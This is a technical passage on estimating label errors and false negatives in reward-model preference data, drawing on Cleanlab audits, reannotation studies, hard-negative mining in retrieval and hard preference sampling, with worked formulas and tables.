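Cleanlab is an open-source program for finding label errors in classification datasets. It uses a method that Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) set out in *Confident Learning*. A classifier first predicts the label of every example, with cross-validation so that it never trains on the example it is predicting. For each label $j$, the program then calculates a threshold, the average probability that the classifier gives to $j$ on the $n_j$ examples that carry it:

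$$t_j = \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{x \text{ labelled } j} \hat{p}_j(x)$$

An example with a label other than $j$ counts as a probable $j$ if its predicted probability of $j$ is at least $t_j$. The program uses these counts to estimate what share of the labels are wrong. A common version then flags that share of the dataset, starting with the examples where the classifier most strongly favours another label.

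The method assumes that every example has one true label and that the chance of an error depends only on that label. Preference data fit neither assumption well, because a tie has no true label and errors are much more common on close pairs than on easy ones.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran Cleanlab on five well-known datasets. These include SHP, which consists of Reddit comments ranked by readers' votes; UltraFeedback, which consists of responses scored by GPT-4; PKU-SafeRLHF, which consists of conversations labelled for safety and helpfulness; and HelpSteer, a predecessor of the Nvidia datasets described earlier.

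| Dataset | Who labelled it | Samples | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 169,809 | 47.77% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 125,334 | 38.97% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 5,957 | 6.09% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 1,013 | 3.58% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language model | 118,251 | 1,702 | 1.44% |

Pan and colleagues call these shares estimated noise ratios and describe the worst as "severe corruption nearing 50%". But each sample in their study is a single response, so a flag doesn't mean that two responses are in the wrong order.

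For their experiments on HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, Pan and colleagues labelled each response positive if its score was above the dataset's median and negative otherwise. They treated these labels as the ground truth and added artificial errors to them. If they used the same labels for the table, the UltraFeedback figure is the share of responses that seem to be on the wrong side of the median. If two responses scored 9 and 8 both belonged above the median, Cleanlab would not flag the pair, even if the one scored 8 were better.

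HH-RLHF records only which response in each pair was chosen. Its 321,600 samples are exactly twice the 160,800 pairs in its training set, so Pan and colleagues probably counted each response separately, with the label "chosen" or "rejected". A classifier that sees one response at a time has no information about the other response in the pair. In the tablecloth example, the answer that scored 0.95 was rejected in favour of one that scored 1.0. On its own it looks like a typical chosen response, so Cleanlab might well flag its "rejected" label although the comparison was right. Cleanlab might also flag the better of two dreadful answers, because its "chosen" label looks wrong. Some of the flagged rejected responses may be acceptable, but the total also includes poor responses that were chosen and the classifier's mistakes.

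A weak classifier also raises the total. Suppose half the responses are winners and the classifier's predictions are unrelated to the labels. Half the responses then fall on the wrong side of the thresholds, so the method estimates a 50% error rate even if every label is correct. The SHP figure is close to 50%, which may mean only that it is hard to tell from a Reddit comment alone whether it beat another comment.

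In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller applied this method to ten ordinary classification datasets of images, text and audio, and showed each flagged example to five crowdworkers. On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flags as errors. The rate ranged from 15% for handwritten digits (15 of 100) to 90% for audio clips (275 of 307).

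Of the ten datasets, the film reviews labelled positive or negative are perhaps the closest to preference data. Of 1,310 flagged reviews, the workers upheld the original label on 585, agreed on the opposite label for 173, and reached no majority on 552. Northcutt and colleagues counted the last two groups as errors, which put the error rate among flagged reviews at 55%, although the workers agreed on the opposite label for only 13%.

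### Asking people again

Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, combined reward models with new human judgements. They took eight reward models that did well on RewardBench, an earlier version of the benchmark described above, because outside models are less likely to have absorbed the errors in HH-RLHF. For each pair they counted how many of the eight preferred the chosen response:

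| Models that agree with the label | Helpful pairs | Harmless pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 8.0% | 7.1% |
| 1–3 | 14.2% | 30.9% | 18.7% |
| 4–7 | 36.6% | 38.7% | 37.2% |
| All 8 | 42.4% | 22.3% | 37.1% |

They describe the first two rows, which hold just over 25% of the data, as showing low or no agreement. Three members of their lab then judged 160 pairs, 40 from each row. For each pair, the judges said whether the chosen response was better, the rejected one was better, both were good or both were bad, and wrote down their reasons.

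*Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, a position paper by the group from the following year, reports pooled results for 160 pairs. The majority preferred the rejected response in 25% of them and called both responses bad in another 25%. Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.46.

If these are the same 160 pairs, the 25% is not an estimate for HH-RLHF, because pairs on which all eight models opposed the label would make up a quarter of the sample but only 7.1% of the dataset, and these are the pairs most likely to be mislabelled. The rate for the whole dataset would be about 7% if all 40 flipped labels had come from those pairs, and 25% if they had been spread evenly over the four rows. Yeh and colleagues found that the share of flipped labels fell as more models agreed with the label, so the true rate should lie between 7% and 25%, apart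 from sampling error and the different mix of helpful and harmless pairs.

The labels on the "both are bad" pairs may be arbitrary, but the rejected response deserved to be rejected, so these pairs are not false negatives. Yeh and colleagues count them as unreliable feedback and recommend offering the option during annotation so that developers can remove them.

The researchers identified six sources of unreliability from the raters' notes. The table gives each source's share within three groups of pairs: those where all eight models and the human majority contradicted the label, those where both responses were bad, and those where the three raters disagreed.

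| Source | Label contradicted | Both bad | Raters disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake by the original annotator | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Highly subjective question | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Different thresholds for the same criterion | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Harmful suggestions in both responses | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| False or irrelevant content in both | 9% | 36% | 4% |

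In a typical mistake, a user liked the idea of board games for a date and asked for other activities. The chosen response suggested board games again, while the rejected one suggested dancing, hiking and cooking together. Clear mistakes like this made up only about two thirds of the first column, even though eight reward models and a human majority had all disagreed with the labels there. That column covers at most 40 pairs, so its percentages are rough. The last column has almost no clear mistakes, and most of its disagreements were about taste or how serious a flaw was.

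### Why a flagged share is not an error rate

The estimates for HH-RLHF alone now run from 7% to 39%:

| Second opinion | What counts as an error | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Eight outside reward models | All eight prefer the rejected response | 7.1% |
| Same eight models | At least five prefer the rejected response | 25.8% |
| Ten reward models trained on the dataset | Their average score favours the rejected response | about 25% |
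| Three people | Most of them prefer the rejected response | 25% of an unrepresentative sample |
| Cleanlab | The label looks unlikely given the response | 39.0% |

Three of the five figures are close to 25%, but this is partly a coincidence. Yeh and colleagues could have set their threshold at four or six models, and the human figure depends on how they selected the pairs.

Counting the pairs that a detector flags can greatly overestimate how many are mislabelled, even if the detector is good. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 pairs (10%) are mislabelled, and a detector catches 80% of the wrong labels but also flags 15% of the right ones. It flags 800 wrong labels and 1,350 right ones, for a total of 2,150. That is 21.5% of the dataset, more than twice the true error rate, and only 37% of the flagged labels are wrong. The detector also misses 200 errors. If the dataset had no errors, the detector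 would still flag 15% of the pairs.

In general, if a detector flags a share $f$ of the data, catches a share $h$ of the errors and wrongly flags a share $b$ of the correct labels, the true error rate is

$$e = \frac{f-b}{h-b}$$

With the numbers above, the estimated error rate is $(0.215-0.15)/(0.80-0.15)$, or 10%. This estimate is very sensitive to $b$. If the detector wrongly flagged 10% of correct labels instead of 15%, the same flagged share would imply an error rate of 16%, and if it wrongly flagged 20%, the error rate would be 2.5%. None of the studies above measured $h$ and $b$ for its detector on preference pairs whose correct labels were known.

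Estimated mislabelling rates vary a lot from one detector to another. Liu, Yi and colleagues tested several reward models on a mixed test set they had already cleaned with GPT-4. Scores from Starling-34B matched the labels on 80% of pairs, and those from Beaver-7B on 46%. If every mismatch were counted as a labelling error, the estimated error rate for the same cleaned labels would be 20% with Starling-34B and 54% with Beaver-7B.

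Measuring $h$ and $b$ properly requires pairs whose correct label is known. Pan and colleagues suggest expert auditing or repeated annotation to get clean labels, but experts disagree too, as OpenAI's own researchers did on more than a quarter of summaries. People can also share a bias. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found that overall preference scores give too little weight to factual accuracy, and that changing how assertive a response sounded also changed how many factual errors annotators reported.

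Many pairs have no true label, so an auditor can at most check whether a careful panel would agree with the existing label if given enough options to express its views.

### An audit by score margin

A developer can audit a sample of pairs to estimate how many in the dataset are mislabelled. The audit should focus on close pairs, where most doubtful labels probably are, but also cover the rest of the dataset.

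The developer first gives every pair a score margin, preferably from a reward model that was not trained on the dataset, and sorts the pairs into bands by margin. Five bands of equal size are convenient. The simplest way to handle negative margins is to ignore the sign, so that a pair on which the reward model strongly contradicts the label goes into a wide-margin band rather than among the close calls. The developer then draws 200 pairs at random from each band.

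Five people judge each pair. They see the responses as A and B in random order, without the original label or margin, and pairs from all the bands are mixed together. They answer "A", "B" or "tie", because option names such as "chosen is better" would reveal the original label. They also tick "both acceptable" if both responses would satisfy the user. An answer needs at least three of the five votes to become the verdict. If no answer gets three, the pair counts as a tie.

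| Panel's choice | Both acceptable? | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected response | Either | Flipped label |
| Tie | Yes | Tie between acceptable responses |
| Tie | No | Two poor responses, with an arbitrary label |
| Chosen response | Yes | Correct label, worse but acceptable loser |
| Chosen response | No | True negative |

Suppose that in the closest band the panels find 25 flipped labels, 55 ties between acceptable responses and 10 ties between poor ones. The label is then doubtful in 90 pairs of 200, or 45%. The 95% margin of error is

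$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.45 \times 0.55}{200}} \approx 0.07$$

so the share for the whole band is 45%, give or take 7 points. Halving that uncertainty would take 800 pairs.

In the other 110 pairs, the panels agree with the label. If they tick "both acceptable" in 70 of these, the band contains 150 false negatives (25 flipped labels, 55 acceptable ties and 70 acceptable losers), or 75% of its pairs, give or take 6 points, although only 45% of the labels are doubtful. None of the HH-RLHF estimates in the table above distinguishes the rate of false negatives from the rate of doubtful labels.

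To estimate the rate for the whole dataset, the developer weights each band's rate by its share of the pairs. If the five equal bands had 90, 60, 36, 20 and 12 doubtful labels, the overall rate would be 21.8%, give or take about 2.4 points. If the bands were unequal, a simple average would have the same problem as the 25% figure from Yeh and colleagues.

The margins of error account only for chance in which pairs were sampled, not for raters' mistakes. If each rater independently picks the wrong response 16% of the time, the rate implied earlier by 73% agreement, a majority of three is wrong on about 7% of pairs and a majority of five on about 3%. Even a dataset with no errors would therefore seem to have a few flipped labels. The problem is worse on near-ties because some raters will guess instead of answering "tie", so a 3–2 vote for the rejected response is poor evidence of a flip. The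 audit should publish the vote counts so that readers can apply a stricter rule.

The developer can also test a detector on the same 1,000 pairs, again weighting each band by its size, to estimate $h$ and $b$. These give an estimate of how many of the detector's flags on the unaudited pairs are correct. Yeh and colleagues suggest having annotators recheck labels that every reward model contradicts, and assigning extra annotators to pairs on which the models disagree.

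### Tasks with checkable answers

When a question has a known answer, researchers can count wrongly rejected responses more directly. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) generated four solutions to each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems and checked them with Prime Verifier, a rule-based program that compares a final answer with the reference answer. The program rejected about 226,000 solutions that were in the required format. Two language models then re-examined these, and both judged 87,000 of them correct, which is 38.5% of the rejected solutions but less than 9% of all the solutions generated. The researchers checked 200 of the 87,000 by hand and found one mistake, so the count includes few wrong answers, though it may miss correct ones on which the two models disagreed. Most of the wrongly rejected answers differed from the reference only in wording, formatting or notation,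 such as an interval written as an inequality. These errors also affected training, because with the method Xu and colleagues used, the model learns nothing from a problem when all eight of its attempts get the same reward. Early in one run, the program found no correct answer among the eight attempts on 50% of the problems, compared with 35% according to the language models.

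## How search training deals with hard negatives that are correct answers

A text retriever searches a collection of passages, sometimes millions, for those that answer a query. Developers train it on correct and incorrect passages, much as they train a reward model on chosen and rejected responses. A false negative in search is a passage that answers the query but appears in the training data as an incorrect one. Search researchers have counted these passages and measured the harm they do, and some of the remedies they have tested also suit preference pairs.

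### How a retriever learns

Many retrievers are dual encoders, in which one neural network turns the query into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and another does the same for each passage. The similarity $s(q,p)$ of query $q$ and passage $p$ is the dot product of their embeddings.

A training example consists of a query, a passage that someone marked as answering it (the positive, $p^+$) and $m$ other passages (the negatives, $p_j^-$). Training minimises the contrastive loss:

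$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{s(q,p^+)}}{e^{s(q,p^+)} + \sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{s(q,p_j^-)}}$$

The loss is small when the positive scores far above every negative. With a single negative, it equals $-\log\sigma(s(q,p^+)-s(q,p^-))$, which is the Bradley–Terry loss used for reward models, with similarity in place of the quality score.

Usually nobody has judged the negatives. MS MARCO, a popular training collection built from Bing searches, has 8.8 million passages and an average of only 1.1 marked positives per question. Qu, Ding and colleagues (2020) point out in *RocketQA* that annotators see only the top few results of an existing search method and are likely to miss other correct passages. Developers draw negatives from the unmarked passages. The negatives that take the least work to get are the positives of the other questions in the same training batch. These are almost always wrong answers,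 but most are too easy to rule out, such as a passage about tendon injuries for a question about radio frequencies.

Easy negatives have little effect on training because the loss pushes each negative's similarity down in proportion to its share of the denominator. If the positive has a similarity of 10 and two negatives have similarities of 9 and 2, the negatives' shares are 0.27 and 0.00025, so training pushes about 1,100 times harder on the closer one.

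Developers therefore search for hard negatives, unmarked passages that closely resemble a correct answer. According to *Remining Hard Negatives for Generative Pseudo Labeled Domain Adaptation* (Yuksel, Rau and Kamps, 2025), early systems drew them from the top results of BM25, a formula that ranks passages by the words they share with the query. Later systems used the top results of the retriever being trained and refreshed them as it improved. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found that training with only in-batch negatives gave worse retrieval than training with hard negatives on most of 14 datasets.

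But a passage may also have a similarity of 9 because it answers the question, and then the strongest push in the example falls on a correct answer.

### How many hard negatives are correct

For 100 MS MARCO questions, Qu and colleagues read the passages that their retriever ranked highest and that nobody had marked as positive. About 70% were correct or highly relevant. One question asked for the name of the test for a ruptured Achilles tendon. Both the marked passage and the top-ranked unmarked passage named the Thompson test, but the unmarked one would have become a hard negative.

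They then trained retrievers with different negatives and scored each retriever by MRR@10. Each question's score is 1 divided by the rank of the first marked passage, or zero if none is in the top ten, and MRR@10 is the average over all questions. The table shows this average multiplied by 100.

| Negatives | MRR@10 |
|---|---|
| Random | 33.3 |
| Random plus unfiltered hard negatives | 26.0 |
| Random plus filtered hard negatives | 36.4 |

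Training with unfiltered hard negatives gave worse results than training without hard negatives. The metric may understate the harm, because it gives credit only for passages marked as correct. A retriever loses points when it ranks an unmarked correct answer above the marked one, so learning to avoid unmarked correct answers should, if anything, have raised its score.

In *WebFAQ 2.0*, Dinzinger, Topi and colleagues (2026) found a similar drop with questions and answers from websites' FAQ pages. They retrieved 200 candidate answers per question with BM25, re-ranked them with a stronger model and used the top four as negatives. On six languages of MIRACL, a separate search benchmark, the resulting retriever averaged 30.8 out of 100, compared with 40.9 for one trained on random negatives. The researchers blame false negatives, though they did not count them.

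A metric based only on the rank of the first correct result can hide this kind of damage. *Beyond Recall Saturation* (2026) trained a legal search model with several ways of choosing hard negatives. Repeatedly using the model being trained to choose them gave the best MRR on one test set, 0.80, but the share of relevant documents in the top 30 fell from 0.63 before this training to 0.52. False negatives would produce this pattern, but other causes could too.

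The largest count comes from *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance* (Thakur, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which used two OpenAI language models to check the hard negatives in public training sets. The cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini, screened every example, and GPT-4o re-examined those it flagged. The table gives the number of examples in which GPT-4o found at least one false negative.

| Dataset | Training examples | With a false negative | Share |
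|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | 485,823 | 326,301 | 67% |
| FiQA (finance) | 5,500 | 1,833 | 33% |
| Natural Questions | 58,568 | 19,199 | 33% |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 29,096 | 3,577 | 12% |
| HotpotQA | 84,516 | 4,756 | 6% |
| SciDocsRR (science) | 12,655 | 351 | 3% |

The paper's text gives 56% for MS MARCO, but its counts work out at 67%.

The 67% from Thakur and colleagues and the 70% from Qu and colleagues measure different things. Thakur and colleagues counted examples with at least one false negative, and each MS MARCO example has 25 hard negatives. Of the affected examples, 58% had only one false negative and 19% had two. If MS MARCO follows this pattern, GPT-4o judged only about 4% to 7% of the dataset's hard negatives to be correct answers. Qu and colleagues counted passages, looked only at the top of the ranking and included any that were "highly relevant". The share of false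 negatives therefore depends heavily on how far down the ranking the negatives come from.

Splitting documents into passages can create more false negatives. *MoganColBERT-TR* (2026), a Turkish retriever, was trained on passages cut from documents, with each document's title as the query. A second passage from the same document naturally ranks near the top for that title, but only one of the two is labeled as the positive.

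### Filtering the negatives

The simplest remedy is to skip the top of the ranking. *Piccolo2* (2024), which describes a text-embedding model, drew 15 negatives at random from ranks 50 to 100, because higher-ranked ones typically made the model worse. But a fixed window doesn't adjust for the number of correct answers. It leaves out the most useful negatives when a question has only one correct answer, and is full of correct answers when a question has 80.

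Qu and colleagues filtered hard negatives with a cross-encoder, a model that reads the query and passage together and scores their relevance. It is more accurate than a dual encoder but too slow to run on a whole collection. They trained a retriever on random negatives, then trained the cross-encoder on marked positives and on negatives drawn at random from the retriever's top 1,000 results. When they retrained the retriever, they used a top-ranked passage as a hard negative only if the cross-encoder scored it below 0.1. This filter produced the rise in MRR@10 from 26.0 to 36.4. They also used the cross-encoder to label passages for new questions, counting scores above 0.9 as positive and below 0.1 as negative, which raised MRR@10 to 37.0. In a manual check, more than 90% of its labels were right.

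In *RocketQA*, Qu and colleagues used passages that scored between 0.1 and 0.9 as neither positives nor negatives. Dinzinger and colleagues also tried a filter that they describe as following *RocketQA*, but it drew negatives from these doubtful passages and discarded those that scored above 0.9 or below 0.1. The filter helped, but random negatives remained the safer choice overall. The same score may mean different things on the two cross-encoders, so the choice of range may explain only part of the gap between the two studies.

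A cross-encoder can also miss false negatives, since its own training data contain them. Thakur and colleagues had six existing cross-encoders re-rank the hard negatives and checked whether the false negatives GPT-4o had identified ranked highest. The best cross-encoder on HotpotQA found 64% of them, and the best on FiQA found 53%. Some of the misses may be GPT-4o's mistakes.

Other developers use the cross-encoder's score as a training target and label nothing as negative. The usual loss for this, MarginMSE, is

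$$\Big(\big[s(q,p^+)-s(q,p^-)\big]-\big[c(q,p^+)-c(q,p^-)\big]\Big)^2$$

where $c$ is the cross-encoder's score. If the cross-encoder scores two passages equally, the target gap is zero and the retriever has no reason to separate them. Dinzinger and colleagues found that this loss beat the contrastive loss in most languages other than English, but English results got worse.

Soft targets also make it less risky to look for harder negatives. Yuksel and colleagues trained with MarginMSE and refreshed the hard negatives every 30,000 steps. Average retrieval quality rose from 46.4 to 47.7, with gains on 13 of 14 datasets. The cross-encoder scored the adapted retriever's negatives as more relevant to the query than the original ones. With the contrastive loss, those higher scores would suggest more correct answers among the negatives, but MarginMSE gives a more relevant passage a smaller target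 gap.

### Thresholds relative to the positive

Moreira, Osmulski and colleagues (2024), in *NV-Retriever*, set the cut-off separately for each query, using the score of its positive. The developers of *NV-Embed* (2024), an embedding model from Nvidia, used the rule in this form:

$$\text{highest score allowed for a negative} = 0.95 \times \text{score of the positive}$$

A separate embedding model supplies the scores. If the positive scores 0.80, the ceiling is 0.76. The rule discards candidates at 0.83 and 0.78 as possible correct answers, and the hardest remaining negative might be one at 0.75. If another query's positive scores only 0.60, the ceiling is 0.57, and the rule would discard a passage at 0.75.

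The rule takes little compute and is widely used. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026), a family of models that search page images, still uses the 95% setting, and Sentence Transformers, a software library for training embedding models, offers a similar threshold as an option.

Thakur and colleagues object that the rule assumes false negatives score above 95% of the positive's score for every query. A correct answer in unusual words may score 0.70 and stay among the negatives, while a wrong answer that repeats the question may score 0.78 and be removed. A more accurate scoring model can help somewhat. *Reason to Contrast* (2026) selected negatives for image and video search with a re-ranking model and reached 74.7% on its benchmark, compared with 74.0% for Moreira and colleagues' method.

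### Relabelling with language models

Thakur and colleagues compared three ways of handling the false negatives they had identified: discarding the whole training example, removing only the false negatives, or turning them into extra positives. The table gives nDCG@10 averaged over 16 test datasets. This score is higher when relevant passages appear near the top of the first ten results. E5 is a small retriever with 110 million parameters, and Qwen2.5-7B is a much larger one.

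| Treatment | E5, all 16 | E5, 7 unseen in training | Qwen2.5-7B, all 16 | Qwen2.5-7B, 7 unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them in | 0.508 | 0.425 | 0.504 | 0.441 |
| Discard the example | 0.506 | 0.423 | – | – |
| Remove the false negatives | 0.511 | 0.431 | 0.502 | 0.433 |
| Make them positives | 0.515 | 0.445 | 0.518 | 0.454 |

Removing the false negatives did little for E5 and slightly hurt Qwen2.5-7B. Relabelling them produced the clear gains, so much of the benefit probably came from learning that more answers were correct. Discarding whole examples removed about 52% of the training data but lowered the score by only 0.002. The gains were larger on unfamiliar datasets, and relabelling slightly lowered E5's score on some familiar ones, such as FEVER and Natural Questions.

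The relabelling also introduced errors. Three people judged 670 of the hard negatives. Their agreement with GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.39, compared with 0.32 for GPT-4o-mini. For a question about which of two named publications was a food magazine, GPT-4o accepted passages about other food magazines. In other cases the original label was wrong. For a question about when the top ice hockey league was founded, one passage labelled positive gave the founding year of a single team, and the passage with the right year was among the negatives. Some queries were so vague that almost any passage fitted, so Thakur and colleagues dropped examples with more than seven false negatives.

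Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ARHN*, relabelled the same datasets with Qwen3-32B, a language model that anyone can download. The model first copied out the part of each passage that answered the query, or reported that there was none. It then ranked these extracts by how well they answered the query, and a fixed rule decided what to do with each hard negative:

| Finding | Action | Example |
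|---|---|---|
| Its extract ranks above the positive's | Make it a positive | Gives the exact day Congress recognised the Pledge of Allegiance, where the positive gives only the year |
| It has an extract, but a lower-ranked one | Remove it | Names one drug that causes an irregular heartbeat, where the positive lists several others |
| It contains no answer | Keep it as a negative | – |

For E5, the average score rose from 0.508 to 0.521, compared with 0.515 for Thakur and colleagues' GPT-4o relabelling and 0.511 for the 95% rule. The figures for the untreated data and for GPT-4o relabelling match on every dataset those that Thakur and colleagues published, so they appear to come from that earlier paper. Differences in the training set-up could therefore account for some of the lead.

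Choi and colleagues also report results for each action alone, but the E5 scores for relabelling alone are unreliable. All 16 match, to three decimal places, the scores that Thakur and colleagues published for removing the negatives that GPT-4o-mini had flagged, almost certainly because of a copying error. The results for a second, larger retriever don't have this problem. Its score rose from 0.546 to 0.547 with removal alone, 0.551 with relabelling alone and 0.554 with both, which again suggests that relabelling matters more than removal.

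When the judge was Qwen3-8B, a smaller and weaker version of the same language model, E5's score fell to 0.501, below the result for untreated data. Out of ten hard negatives per query, the small model promoted 3.1 and removed 3.9 on average, while the large one promoted 1.6 and removed 2.2. The small model therefore labeled 70% of hard negatives as containing at least part of an answer, compared with 38% for the large one. Agreement with people was modest for both, with kappas of 0.31 and 0.37.

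### Subtracting the hidden positives

Filtering and relabelling require judging each passage. Chuang, Robinson and colleagues correct the loss for the expected share of hidden positives without identifying any of them in *Debiased Contrastive Learning* (2020). They worked mainly with unlabelled images. The positive for an image $x$ is an altered copy, such as a crop, and the negatives are other images drawn at random. If a dataset has ten equally common kinds of object, on average one negative in ten shows the same kind as $x$.

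Let $\tau$ be that chance, and let $p$, $p^+$ and $p^-$ be the distributions of all images, images of the same kind as $x$ and images of other kinds. Then $p = \tau p^+ + (1-\tau)p^-$. Rearranging gives the average that the contrastive loss needs, taken over true negatives only:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p^-}[e^{s}] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{p}[e^{s}] - \tau\,\mathbb{E}_{p^+}[e^{s}]}{1-\tau}$$

Both terms in the numerator can be estimated without labels. With $N$ random images $u_i$ and $M$ positives $v_k$, the estimate is

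$$g = \max\left\{\frac{1}{1-\tau}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{s(x,u_i)} - \frac{\tau}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} e^{s(x,v_k)}\right),\; e^{-1/t}\right\}$$

and the corrected loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{s(x,x^+)}}{e^{s(x,x^+)} + N g}$$

The constant $t$ sets the scale of the similarities, and $e^{-1/t}$ is a floor that stops the estimate from becoming negative.

Suppose $\tau = 0.1$, and $e^s$ averages 2.0 over random images and 7.0 over positives. The corrected average is $(2.0 - 0.1 \times 7.0)/0.9$, or 1.44, so the loss pushes the negatives away less strongly than it would with 2.0. If a developer wrongly set $\tau$ to 0.3, the subtraction would give a negative number, so the estimate would drop to its floor, about 0.14 when $t = 0.5$, and the loss would barely push the negatives away.

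The method therefore requires a value for $\tau$ in advance and a sample of genuine positives. Chuang and colleagues suggest estimating $\tau$ from other data or trying several values. They also use the same $\tau$ for every example, an assumption that *Sample-Specific Debiasing for Better Image-Text Models* (2023) aims to relax. The correction raised classification accuracy by 4.26 points on STL10, an image dataset, and from 73.6% to 74.6% on a 100-class dataset, where hidden positives are rarer. On sentence data, it improved results on four of six tasks.

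*Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples* (Robinson, Chuang and colleagues, 2020) added a preference for hard negatives. The method weights each random example by $e^{\beta s}$, so a larger $\beta$ puts more weight on close examples, and then subtracts hidden positives as before. Setting $\beta = 0$ gives the earlier method. Accuracy on STL10 was 7.3 points higher than the uncorrected baseline and 3.2 points higher than the best result for the correction alone.

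Larger values of $\beta$ did not always help, but when Robinson and colleagues replaced the altered copies with real images of the same class, accuracy kept rising with $\beta$ until it levelled off. They suggest that altered copies don't represent the full range of positives well, so the correction removes only some of the positives hidden among the negatives. The remaining ones do the most harm when examples close to $x$ get more weight, because many of those examples belong to the same class as $x$.

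The formula also under-corrects more as the negatives get harder. In the example above, hidden positives are 10% of the random images, but with $\beta = 1$ they carry $0.1 \times 7.0 / 2.0$, or 35%, of the weight. Robinson and colleagues still subtract a share of $\tau$, which is exact only at $\beta = 0$. There is also little evidence that combining hard sampling with the correction works for text, because a positive $\tau$ made training numerically unstable in their sentence experiments and they reported hard sampling there without the correction.

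*I-Con* (2025) proposes a simpler alternative that leaves the model's side of the loss unchanged and gives the supposed negatives some probability of being positives in the target.

### What applies to preference pairs

Picking rejected responses for preference data because they score close to the chosen one collects more ties and acceptable answers, just as hard negative mining collects correct passages. The weighting that Zou and colleagues use in hard preference sampling has the same effect, since it penalises the closest responses most.

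False-negative rates from search don't carry over to preference data. Nobody has looked at most search negatives, whereas a person or a model has normally compared a rejected response with the chosen one. The 70% figure from Qu and colleagues describes only unread passages at the top of a ranking.

Relevance is also closer to a yes-or-no fact than preference is. Two passages can both name the Thompson test, and marking the second as correct doesn't contradict the label on the first. A preference pair allows only one winner, so an acceptable loser can't become a second chosen response. A developer would have to swap the labels, record a tie or add a separate judgement of acceptability. Removing one false negative from a list of 25 leaves 24 to learn from, but removing the rejected response from a pair leaves no comparison.

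Choi and colleagues' procedure is the easiest to adapt because it checks whether each passage contains an answer before ranking the passages. Applied to preference pairs, the same two steps would distinguish rejected responses that are better than the chosen one, those that are worse but acceptable, and true negatives.

The 95% rule needs to be adapted for reward scores, because they have no fixed zero. In the tablecloth example, the chosen answer scored 1.0, so the ceiling is 0.95 and the long-winded answer at 0.6 counts as a safe negative. If every score were 10 points higher, the ceiling would be 10.45 and the same answer, now at 10.6, would count as a possible false negative. Requiring a minimum margin between the two scores avoids this problem.

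The statistical correction is harder to adapt because it requires knowing what share of rejected responses are acceptable. That share varies between prompts and between people, so no single $\tau$ would fit. Like the error rates in Pan and colleagues' noise equation, it also can't be determined from the labels.

Relabelling also depends on taste when the question is which response is better. A language model that rates long answers higher would relabel long rejected responses as better throughout a dataset, and for users who want short answers, the new labels would be less accurate than the originals. Even on the narrower question of whether a passage answers a query, the best judges in these studies agreed with people at kappas of only 0.37 and 0.39.

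## Choosing which rejected response to train against

A developer who samples many responses to each prompt has to decide which to reject. Rejecting the lowest scorer is the safest way to avoid false negatives, but the model may already avoid responses that bad. Rejecting the runner-up gives the model a finer distinction to learn, but the label between the top two is nearly random, and the rejected response is probably acceptable.

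The usual choice is best-against-worst pairing, in which the highest-scoring response is chosen and the lowest-scoring one is rejected. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes using it to train a Japanese language model. The developers sampled four responses to each prompt and had another language model score them from 1 to 10. They dropped pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, to keep the model from learning to prefer longer responses. *BEACON* (2025), a method for deciding how many responses to sample, used best-against-worst pairing with 16 samples as its baseline. In the tablecloth example, this pairing rejects the answer that would ruin the cloth.

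### Hard preference sampling

Hard preference sampling (HPS), which Zou and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, is designed to do the opposite. It starts with $n$ responses to a prompt, of which $y_1$ is the best and the other $N = n-1$ are losers. Each loser gets a weight that depends on its estimated reward $r_{\text{est}}$, which normally comes from a reward model:

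$$q_i = \frac{e^{\gamma\, r_{\text{est}}(x,y_i)}}{\sum_{j=2}^{n} e^{\gamma\, r_{\text{est}}(x,y_j)}}$$

The loss for the prompt is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HPS}} = -\log \frac{e^{r_\theta(y_1)}}{e^{r_\theta(y_1)} + N\sum_{i=2}^{n} q_i\, e^{r_\theta(y_i)}}, \qquad r_\theta(y) = \beta\, h_\theta(y)$$

where $h_\theta(y)$ is the DPO measure of how far training has raised or lowered the probability of $y$. If $\gamma$ is zero, all losers have equal weight and the formula is the contrastive loss used for text retrievers. A positive $\gamma$ shifts the weight towards the losers with the highest scores, and a negative one towards those with the lowest.

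Zou and colleagues introduce $\gamma$ as a number greater than 1, but in their experiments it rises from −5 to 5, changing after each fifth of training. If the five values are evenly spaced, the four losers in the tablecloth example get these shares of the weight:

| Score of the rejected response | Acceptable? | γ = −5 | γ = −2.5 | γ = 0 | γ = 2.5 | γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 0.07% | 2.1% | 25% | 62.6% | 83.5% |
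| 0.6 | yes | 0.4% | 5.1% | 25% | 26.1% | 14.5% |
| 0.2 | no | 2.9% | 13.7% | 25% | 9.6% | 2.0% |
| −0.5 | no | 96.6% | 79.1% | 25% | 1.7% | 0.06% |

Training therefore begins with something close to best-against-worst pairing and ends with narrowly rejected responses. The two acceptable answers get 49% of the weight averaged over the whole run, about what they would get if the developer picked rejected responses at random, but 98% in the last stage.

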